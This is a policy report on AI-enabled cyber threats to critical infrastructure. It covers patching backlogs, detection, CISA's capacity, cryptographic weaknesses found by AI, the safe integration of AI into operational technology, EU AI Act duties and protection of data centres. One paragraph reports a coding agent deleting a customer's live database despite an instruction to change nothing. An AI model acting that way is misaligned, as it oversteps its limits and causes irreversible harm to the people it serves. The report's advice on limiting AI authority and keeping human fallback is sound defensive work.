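Controllers should not accept connections directly from office computers. Operators usually put an intermediate network between them and allow only a short list of connections through it. If data only has to flow out, such as tank levels for the billing office, a one-way device physically prevents anything from coming back. Over the years managers make exceptions, often for a supplier's maintenance line, and then forget them. A human attacker might miss a forgotten connection, but an AI agent that can try every route overnight probably won't, so the operator should have a trusted tester try every route first.

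Stolen passwords still give attackers an easy way into systems. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. Those devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key.

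GAO adds that AI can produce high-quality phishing messages and deepfakes. Staff can no longer rely on misspellings to spot a fake, so a hardware key that works only on the real site protects them better than another training course.

CISA's testers examined two infrastructure organisations and found that neither had rules restricting how software accounts log in to its cloud services, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). The testers had never seen any organisation use such rules. An operator that gives AI agents their own accounts will add to this weakness unless it sets those rules first.

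### Patching when reports outrun repairs

AI has changed patching more than any other step. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws, which would be about 1,400 of the 100,000. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had fixed in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

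Finding a software flaw is now often quicker than fixing it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate could be higher, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. But many maintainers are volunteers with limited time to work through so many reports.

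Even a finished fix protects nobody until the operator installs it. Suppose that 50 fixes a month apply to a small utility's equipment and that its one technician can test and install 20. If *a* fixes arrive each month and the technician installs *c*, the backlog after *t* months is

(*a* − *c*) × *t*

or 360 fixes after a year. The table assumes that attackers exploit 1.4% of the flaws and compares two ways of ordering the work. The other numbers are invented.

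| Fixes arriving each month | Order of work | Installed in a year | Backlog after a year | Exploited flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Oldest first | 240 | 360 | About 5 |
| 50 | Known exploited first | 240 | 360 | 0 |
| 100 | Oldest first | 240 | 960 | About 13 |
| 100 | Known exploited first | 240 | 960 | 0 |

Installing fixes for exploited flaws first removes the part of the backlog that attackers are using, though it does not shrink the backlog overall. When 50 fixes arrive each month, fewer than one on average concerns an exploited flaw, so the technician can install it immediately and then work on the others. Under the oldest-first rule, a fix that arrived at the end of the first year would wait 18 months. In principle, a technician installing 20 fixes a month could cover every exploited flaw until about 1,430 fixes were arriving each month. CISA publishes a free catalogue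 of flaws that attackers have exploited, so even a utility with no security staff can use this method.

The zeros in the table assume that the technician learns of the exploitation at once. In practice, someone has to be attacked, notice the attack and report it. If the report comes an average of two months after the fix, one or two dangerous flaws will be open at any time (0.7 a month × 2 months = 1.4). AI may also help attackers turn a published fix into a working attack sooner. The technician should therefore not wait for the catalogue when a flaw affects a device that outsiders can reach, or one whose failure could hurt people.

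If a controller can't be fixed until the next planned shutdown, or will never get a fix, the operator has to block network access to it instead. AI can help with the other fixes by matching them to the inventory and testing them on a copy of the system. If AI let the technician handle 50 fixes a month instead of 20, the backlog would stop growing.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Coordinated disclosure, the software industry's custom of reporting flaws privately, works only if the people who find a flaw and the developers both keep it secret until a fix is ready. Flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, tested this custom. Researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws and reported them, and the project shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

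Word of the PHP2Shell flaws leaked before fixes were available. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers would use AI to work out the flaws before websites could update, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had exploited decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

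Details of the flaws leaked, but the fixes arrived in time to prevent the worst damage. It is unclear how much the process helped, because the flaws may have been difficult to exploit at scale. The episode also showed the value of being able to take a system offline. A water utility could close its payment website for three days without affecting the water supply, provided the website has no network path to the pumps. A hospital whose staff reach patient records through a web page would find it much harder to shut that page down, and should decide whether to do so before the next leak.

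### Detection

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two simulated attacks, one on a water and wastewater utility and the other on an organisation in the government services sector. It had run them at the same time, with nearly identical methods. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the utility's staff cut off three compromised computers in 2 to 20 minutes and later stopped the testers from getting into the control network. The other organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it, according to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. Its staff were dealing with thousands of routine alerts, worked in disconnected teams and did not know who had authority to act.

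WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, attributes the difference to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting defenders act quickly, not to a bigger budget. This is encouraging for small utilities, though two organisations are a tiny sample. CISA's testers still took full control of the main network at both organisations, including the one that performed better, and got into their cloud accounts. At the utility, they found passwords stored in plain text and some accounts without multi-factor authentication.

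Fast detection matters more against AI-enabled attacks, since a model can take over an unwatched network overnight. GAO notes that defenders already use AI to analyse network traffic, and this is probably the best use of AI at a utility with no night shift. But the utility should decide in advance which devices the software may isolate by itself, because isolating an office laptop is safe but isolating a pump controller usually is not.

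### Manual operation and recovery

If an intruder gets through, the operator needs to keep the service running without the computers it no longer trusts. Staff need to know which valves and pumps they can work by hand, and to have practised doing so. A utility with twelve pumping stations and four people on shift cannot staff every station, so it has to decide beforehand which ones matter most. This planning is more important because AI can help an attacker hit many sites at once, and the neighbouring utilities and contractors who would normally help may have emergencies of their own.

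To recover from an attack, an operator needs clean copies of its controllers' programs and settings as well as its office files. It should keep at least one copy offline, where an intruder cannot delete it, and test restoring a controller from that copy. Before reconnecting anything, staff should change passwords and close the route the attacker used to get in, since an automated attacker can return within minutes.

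Customers also need to know what is happening during an outage. *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications* (Edwards, 2026) describes September guidance from cyber agencies in five countries. The guidance tells service providers to prepare a communications plan that defines what triggers a notice and who approves it, and that includes templates for updates. The plan should not depend on the company's own email, which may be down.

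### What government can supply

A small utility can do much of this itself, but it cannot test its suppliers' software with the strongest models or see attacks on other utilities. Governments and AI companies have begun to help with both.

Early access gives defenders a powerful model before attackers can buy it. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* reports that some AI companies have delayed wide release of their most advanced models so that important partners could fix flaws first. The benefit lasts only until rivals or open-weight developers catch up, and it goes mostly to large companies. A town's waterworks benefits if the maker of its controllers takes part. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, is trying a more direct approach with a pilot that gives state and local governments OpenAI's tools for finding and ranking weaknesses, according to SC Media's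 *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, so a tool that only lengthens their list of flaws could make things worse.

The main federal effort is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that grew out of the June executive order and opened on 14 July. According to the White House (2026), it collects, checks and ranks reports of flaws, and coordinates scanning so that companies do not repeat each other's work. It is also meant to coordinate patch distribution, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Gold Eagle draws on AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos (S&P Global, 2026).

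The White House announcement said the system runs on existing federal authorities and resources, and gave no figure for flaws fixed. Given the ledger figures above, the best measure of Gold Eagle would be the number of fixes operators have installed. A count of reports received would mainly measure how well the models find flaws.

Gold Eagle deals with software flaws. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI-related threats across infrastructure sectors. The centre could warn a hospital about a method that attackers had used against a power company the day before. It would need to send short instructions that a part-time technician can follow, because the operators who most need warnings have little time to interpret them.

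Warnings also have to reach someone who can act on them. The FBI's new cyber strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary by Kathy Hsu, argues for joint exercises with agreed criteria for success. In Hsu's example, the security team detects an intruder, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. Hsu recommends that the partners time each decision, fix the delay and repeat the test.

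### CISA's staff and budget

CISA offers operators free scanning, advice and assessments, but it has lost much of its capacity to deliver them. MeriTalk reported in June that the agency's latest published headcount was 2,389, down from about 3,300 in January 2025. Staffing fell further during the 2026 Homeland Security shutdown. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, or about 21 for every CISA employee, and the agency also has to help protect hospitals, power companies and federal agencies.

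In early 2026, the agency's acting director at the time, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress that "we have the staff that we need", according to Cybersecurity Dive. But by June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wanted to hire about 600 people, which could take a year or more after the Senate confirms a director. In September, about 250 recruits had tentative offers. Even 600 hires would leave the agency around 300 people short of its January 2025 level.

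Yet the President's 2027 budget proposal would cut as much as $707 million and 766 posts from CISA, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). MeriTalk puts the possible job losses at about 900, as does *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the cut would leave CISA with slightly more than $2 billion, down from roughly $3 billion at the start of the administration.

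The Department of Homeland Security is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January. Bennie Thompson, who is in line to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, wants to speed up hiring, extend a grant programme for state and local cybersecurity, and improve support for water utilities. In August, he and other Democrats asked GAO to examine how staff cuts had affected CISA (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

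Money is only part of the problem. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that CISA has been missing from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts warned that without CISA, the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA is still setting up ANCHOR-CI, its new framework for working with industry, which would let operators form smaller regional groups as well as the traditional sector councils.

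### Replacing vulnerable cryptography

AI has also found weaknesses that no operator can patch alone. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies had already warned the US government. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

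Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies described restricted access to the findings and new safeguards against using their models to develop such attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

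Continuing the research but restricting the published details seems better than pausing it. A pause would give operators more time to switch to replacements before somebody publishes a method of attack. But two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too, including some who would tell nobody. Researchers also need to check the replacements. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supporting careful disclosure but opposing a slowdown in research.

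On 30 November Anthropic published an attack, for use on a quantum computer, against certain structured-lattice problems. The replacement US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on the same kind of mathematics. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) that the attack does not break either standard. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to continue switching to the new standards.

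Operators should buy equipment whose cryptographic algorithms they can change with an update. Cryptography protects a utility's remote logins and lets a controller check that an update comes from its manufacturer. A utility should upgrade the cryptography for logins and update signatures first, because a forged login or update could stop the pumps, whereas somebody reading last year's tank levels would do little harm.

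Even if an operator doesn't know which algorithms are weak, it can list where it uses cryptography, ask each supplier when it will support the new standards, and put old controllers behind a gateway that supports them. A utility that still has controllers on the open internet should deal with those first.

### Binding rules, advice and the bill

US operators face very different obligations depending on their sector:

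| Sector | Main federal security rules | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Large power grids | Mandatory standards, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day | Electricity customers |
| Nuclear power | Mandatory cybersecurity plans that the regulator approves and inspects | Plant owners and their customers |
| Major pipelines | Security directives that followed the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack | Pipeline companies and fuel buyers |
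| Water | Risk assessments and emergency plans for systems serving more than 3,300 people, but few specific controls | Water customers, with some public grants and loans |

The Environmental Protection Agency tried in 2023 to have states check cybersecurity when they inspect water systems, but withdrew the policy after several states and water associations sued. The EU's NIS2 Directive goes further by requiring operators in all the main sectors to manage cyber risk through measures such as backups, access control and supplier security. Australia requires many infrastructure owners to maintain a risk-management programme, and China requires operators to test their networks at least once a year.

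Voluntary guidance is quicker to write and easier to adapt than binding rules, and well-run operators follow it, but it has little effect on operators that have neither the money nor a reason to act. Binding rules reach those operators, but can turn into paperwork that takes time away from defence. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked at a House hearing on 2 December how effective a rule could be if it took two or three years to write while the technology changed. His objection is fair for rules about particular AI models, but weaker for a rule against putting pump controllers on the open internet, which would have made sense twenty years ago and still does.

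Most of that hearing concerned AI developers. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation called for mandatory testing before release, incident reports and access for independent evaluators, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wanted agencies to use existing law, arguing that the summer's incidents stemmed from human decisions about test environments and credentials. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology drew on three cyber incidents and a technology outage, and asked Congress to strengthen the country's institutions. A second hearing, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*, is due on 10 December and will cover encryption and readiness for a major incident, with two witnesses from industrial security.

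Both approaches require money. Suppose a security specialist costs $130,000 a year. A utility with 400,000 connections can pay for one by adding about 33 cents to each customer's annual bill, but a utility with 1,300 connections would have to add $100. If a rule required the same staff of both, the smaller utility could not afford to comply.

Customers of large operators can reasonably pay for their own protection. A better arrangement for small operators is a short list of binding requirements: no controllers on the open internet, multi-factor authentication for remote access, offline backups and an annual test of manual operation. State or federal grants should cover the cost. Several utilities could also share one specialist, which would cost $10 per customer for ten utilities with 1,300 connections each.

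Equipment makers should carry part of the cost too, since they decide how long a product receives fixes. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require them to provide security updates, in most cases for at least five years. A utility may use a controller for twenty years, so buyers should negotiate longer support before they sign.

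## Installing AI in infrastructure without making service depend on it

Operators are also installing AI to forecast demand, plan maintenance, read medical scans and monitor their networks. Each use adds a way for the service to fail even without an attack. An operator can keep most of the benefit and avoid most of this risk if the service can continue when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

### Failures with no attacker

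Few public records describe AI failures in waterworks or power grids. The best-documented cases come from hospitals, transport and older kinds of automation.

A model is least reliable in conditions that its training data did not include. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some of them sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. There were so many requests at once that staff replied late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Conventional automation has the same weakness. During a Californian wildfire in 2016, automatic controllers at solar plants wrongly registered brief faults on the power lines as a dangerous drop in the grid's frequency. This error caused most of the grid's loss of about 1,200 megawatts of solar output.

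A model can also drift, meaning that it becomes less accurate as equipment or customers change. For example, a model trained on an old pump may flag its replacement as faulty because the new pump draws less power. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population and the tool was raising false alerts. Researchers at the university found that the tool had also performed poorly on data from 2018 and 2019, missing 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

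Staff who trust a system too much may not notice when it fails. In 2003 the alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped without warning, and for more than an hour control-room staff took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. This contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. The software was not AI, but an AI monitor that failed silently could mislead staff in the same way.

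Staff can also lose the skill to work without the system. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

An AI agent may go beyond its task. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. A company can restore a database from a backup, but an agent's mistake in infrastructure may cause physical damage, such as a water main bursting because the agent stopped the wrong pump.

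One supplier's failure can disrupt many operators at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations. In October 2025, a fault in the automation behind one of Amazon's cloud databases disrupted services at thousands of companies. Neither product was an AI model, but many AI products depend on the same few cloud services and models.

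A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If several utilities share it, each still loses about nine hours, but they all lose the service at the same time. A second supplier helps only if it fails independently of the first, and it may not if both use the same cloud. There is little evidence on AI failures that spread this way. Of the 226 sources in the review by Thapa and colleagues, only 23 dealt with failures that spread between systems, while 157 covered new capabilities for attack and defence.

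### Four principles for operational technology

The main official advice on these risks is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published together. It is voluntary and has four principles.

The first is to understand AI. Operators should agree with the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and any contractor on who is responsible for what. They should also train staff to check the AI's output against another source, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. These models can invent plausible answers and may respond differently to the same input.

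The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the task, since an established technology may do the job with less complexity. In the agencies' fictional example, an operator wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and requires that false alarms be rare. An operator that sets such targets before buying has grounds to reject a product that misses them.

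If the operator decides to use AI, the plant should send data out to it rather than give it a standing connection into the control network. Every process that uses AI needs a way back to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies also want operators to limit how far AI can control equipment without a person's approval.

The third principle covers governance and testing. Managers, plant engineers and security staff should have defined roles. The operator should test the AI on separate equipment before trying it in the live plant, and the tests should become more realistic as the system matures. The operator should also set minimum performance levels and return the plant to non-AI control if the AI falls below them. The agencies acknowledge that most AI standards suit office IT better than OT, and that an AI system may not meet the safety certification a plant requires.

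The fourth principle is to build in oversight and failsafes. The operator should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and log the AI's actions under an identity separate from any employee's. The operator's safety procedures and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The operator should also know the ratio of false alarms to real faults.

This is a long list for a utility with one technician. A way to return to non-AI control should come first, because it helps even with failures nobody predicted.

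### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose an AI system checks 100,000 control decisions a day, such as changes to pump speeds and valve positions, and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day, or about one every 14 minutes. If each took five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than a full eight-hour shift.

Suppose also that 40 decisions a year are dangerous and that the system flags 36 of them. Staff then see about 36,500 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of alarms in a row will probably start dismissing them without looking. If staff wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real alarms, 9 dangerous decisions get past them. Together with the 4 that the system missed, 13 dangerous decisions take effect each year.

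Limiting the AI's authority reduces the number of decisions that need checking. Engineers can set a range of harmless changes and enforce it outside the AI. If 95% of decisions fall within that range, only 5,000 a day need checking, and those checks produce five false alarms. About one alarm in 50 is now real, so staff have more reason to take each one seriously. In the table, they are now assumed to wrongly dismiss only 5% of real alarms.

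The table assumes that a fixed safety system, which the AI cannot alter, prevents damage in 95% of cases, often by stopping the process. It also assumes each dangerous decision that takes effect stops the service for 12 hours, or one hour if staff have practised running the plant by hand.

| Measures in place | False alarms a day | Checking time a day | Dangerous decisions that take effect each year | Cases of damage each year | Hours without service each year |
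|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review only | 100 | 8 h 20 min | 13 | 13 | 156 |
| Plus limits on authority | 5 | 25 min | About 6 | About 6 | About 70 |
| Plus a fixed safety system | 5 | 25 min | About 6 | About 0.3 | About 70 |
| Plus practised manual operation | 5 | 25 min | About 6 | About 0.3 | About 6 |

An operator needs both the safety system, to prevent most of the damage, and manual operation, to shorten the outages, because neither does both.

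The real figures could be worse. If the safety system reads the same faulty sensor as the AI, both can fail together. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a storm, when staff are busiest, as the requests from Waymo's cars did during the power cut. An operator should therefore test the system on data from its worst days as well as an average week.

### Five assurance criteria

Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether a way of securing AI would work in real infrastructure:

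- **Time to containment:** how long it takes from the start of unsafe behaviour until staff have confirmed that they have contained it.
- **Usable explanations:** whether staff under pressure can tell when to trust the AI, override it or fall back to another method.
- **Robustness:** whether the system stays acceptably safe when several kinds of attack and operational stress occur together.
- **Supply-chain control:** whether the operator knows where each model, dataset and component came from, and can quickly undo a bad update.
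- **Incident response:** whether the operator can contain, investigate and recover from a failure that involves AI.

The first criterion is stricter than the usual laboratory measure of how quickly or accurately a detector works. If a detector raises an alarm in one second but staff need 40 minutes to find somebody who can approve a shutdown, containment takes at least 40 minutes. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that supply-chain records show where a model came from, but not that it behaves safely.

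In their account, incident responders have to restore computers and also examine the model, its data, prompts and outputs, the documents it retrieves, the tools it may use and who had authority over the decision. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant starts recommending wrong doses because somebody uploaded an outdated manual. Reinstalling the model would not help. Staff have to stop using the assistant, save the evidence, remove the manual and find out which other tools rely on it. Meanwhile, they need another way to check doses, and someone has to contact the supplier and file any reports the law requires.

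The five criteria come from a literature review rather than incident data, and they have no pass marks, so an operator has to set its own, such as containing a pump controller fault within ten minutes. For high-risk or irreversible actions, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" by default, in which the AI has limited, reversible authority and people can take over. An operator might start the AI with read-only access and keep the system that gives advice separate from the one that moves equipment.

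### What to demand from the supplier

An operator cannot meet several of these criteria without its supplier's help, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs. Its contract should require at least four things:

- Logs of the AI's inputs, outputs, actions and model version, in a format the operator can read and copy to its own storage.
- Notice before the supplier changes the model, with time to test the new version and a right to keep the old one meanwhile. Urgent security fixes need a shorter period.
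- Notice of incidents, including those at other customers. CISA and its partners want suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as ordinary security flaws.
- A way to run without the service. The operator should control when AI features are on, and the equipment should keep its basic functions when they are off.

Some operational technology (OT) devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so a utility that never set out to buy AI can acquire that dependency by replacing a controller. The agencies advise operators to ask suppliers for a list of software components and the location where they host the model. These details would also help reveal whether two suppliers depend on the same cloud.

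A copy of the model on the operator's own computers protects against a cloud outage, but it has the same faults as the original. The plant must therefore also be able to run without AI. The best check is to switch the AI off for a shift at least once a year, and the contract should let the operator do this without losing technical support.

Small utilities rarely have lawyers who can draft such terms, but a planned NIST profile could help them. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from April, describes guidance that would help operators tell suppliers what they need. It would cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, updated on 30 September, mentions no draft.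 Until there is one, groups of utilities could write standard clauses together and refuse to buy without them.

### EU duties for safety components

The EU will make some of these protections compulsory. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 and changed the definition of a safety component.

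Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's guide to the Commission's draft guidelines, describes the category as "a narrow gateway". Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that the draft excludes systems that only inform staff, optimise performance or provide cybersecurity.

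AI that sets pump speeds to save electricity is hard to classify. Its supplier would call it optimisation, but the exception for dangerous failures arguably applies if a wrong setting could cut off water to a hospital. The supplier decides first whether the exception applies, so the operator should ask it for its reasons in writing.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, build in logging and human oversight, and document how the system works. For infrastructure systems, the supplier assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved. The operator must follow the instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

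The supplier also needs a written agreement with the companies that provide its models and components, setting out the information and technical access the supplier will receive. The amended Act adds a fine for breaching this duty. The agreement does not cover what the utility receives, so the utility still needs its own contract.

A system on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling identical units. A waterworks that keeps equipment for twenty years could still be using an exempt system in the late 2040s. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to delay improvements that would count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that may apply to some municipal utilities.

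### What caution costs

Delaying the use of AI can also harm patients. A study published in 2022 examined another sepsis warning system at five hospitals linked to Johns Hopkins University. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts were not confirmed in that time. If the faster response caused the difference, it would mean 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 such patients, but the study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, this result and Michigan's suggest that a hospital should test a product on its own patients rather than reject the whole technology.

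AI can also improve efficiency under strict limits. In 2018 Google let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres and reported average energy savings of about 30%. The local control system checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could take back control at any time. The savings figure is Google's own, and a data centre has better sensors and more engineers than most waterworks.

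A ban on AI would also deprive small utilities of overnight network monitoring, and it might not keep AI out. Thapa and colleagues warn of "shadow AI", staff using unapproved public tools for tasks such as troubleshooting, which may expose operational data. An approved tool with logs is safer than one that managers don't know about.

The right amount of caution depends on what the AI can do. Suppose a plant loses 200 hours of operation a year to generator failures, and predictive maintenance could cut that by 25%, as in the agencies' example. A two-year delay would mean 100 more hours of lost operation. Predictive maintenance only has to read data, and the main risk the agencies list for it is replacing a part too early, so a long delay adds little safety. Approval should be much slower for AI that changes a chemical dose or opens a breaker.

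Operators can adopt advisory AI fairly quickly, as long as staff keep up the routine inspections that would catch what it misses. But if AI controls equipment directly, a person may not be able to approve each action in time when the grid's frequency changes within seconds. Conventional automation should keep controlling frequency, with AI at most adjusting the automation's settings within fixed limits. Before giving AI more control, an operator should have watched it work for a full year, including a heatwave or a hard freeze, and should have run the plant without it.

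## Protecting data centres and model weights

An operator that can run without AI can survive an outage at its AI supplier. Many services will not have that fallback, and they increasingly rely on the same few models and data centres. Governments therefore have to decide whether to protect AI companies' facilities as they protect power stations.

### The case for a seventeenth sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in August 2026 that the President should add AI to the country's sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* applies a four-part test that CISA proposed after Congress told the government to review the list:

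1. Its assets and networks belong together because they do the same kind of work for the economy, the government or the public.
2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

For the first part, ARI groups together the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the chip industry and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. For the second, it cites the use of AI in military targeting, bank fraud detection and grid maintenance, and warns that a flaw in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it. For the third, it argues that no regulator has authority over AI's risks as a whole, and that older rules were not written with poisoned training data or stolen weights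 in mind. For the fourth, it argues that a company can secure only what is within its own perimeter and cannot match a hostile state.

ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week, but people can use AI often without depending on it. An official who uses a chatbot to write memos, for example, could still write them without it. Better evidence of dependence would be the number of essential services that would stop within a day if a particular model went offline.

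Designation would give AI a lead federal agency to coordinate with companies and other departments. Existing sectors coordinate through paired councils, one of companies and one of government bodies. ARI also wants intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share what they can with industry, and the lead agency to identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage.

### Objections to designation

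Data centres and cloud companies already belong largely to the information technology and communications sectors, both led by CISA. In 2024 the White House rejected two similar proposals to create sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy. According to ARI, officials said that space systems were already part of "many different sectors" and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. ARI responds that AI has unusual weaknesses and no adequate regulator. This addresses the objection to the bioeconomy, but the objection to space systems applies to AI at least as well, because ARI's own case rests on AI being used everywhere.

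ARI expects designation as critical infrastructure to bring AI companies under CIRCIA, the law on cyber incident reporting. The gain may be small, because CISA's 2024 proposal would already cover most sizeable companies in the existing sectors. CIRCIA would also miss many control incidents, because it concerns cyber incidents.

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure imposes few binding duties by itself. Water has been a designated sector for decades, and most water utilities still face few specific security rules. ARI in effect accepts this, since it also asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for AI infrastructure. A lead agency would also need staff, and CISA is already understaffed.

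Designation could also direct public support to companies that have little need for it. ARI's proposal includes priority for government resources, possible financing and faster permits, and the main beneficiaries would be among the richest companies in the world. The government could reasonably share intelligence with them at public expense, because an attack on them would hurt their customers. But they should get financing and faster permits only if they meet a security baseline and let inspectors verify that they do.

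Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside water and energy, and set up a government team to monitor threats and coordinate the response to incidents. The designation brought support but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres above a set capacity to manage their risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is 1 megawatt (MW), or 10 MW for a data centre that serves only its owner.

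The British approach seems the better model for a first step, because officials can identify a building and measure its power supply far more easily than they can decide who belongs to an "AI sector". But the approach leaves out the laboratories that hold model weights, so those laboratories need separate rules.

### The attacks in the Gulf

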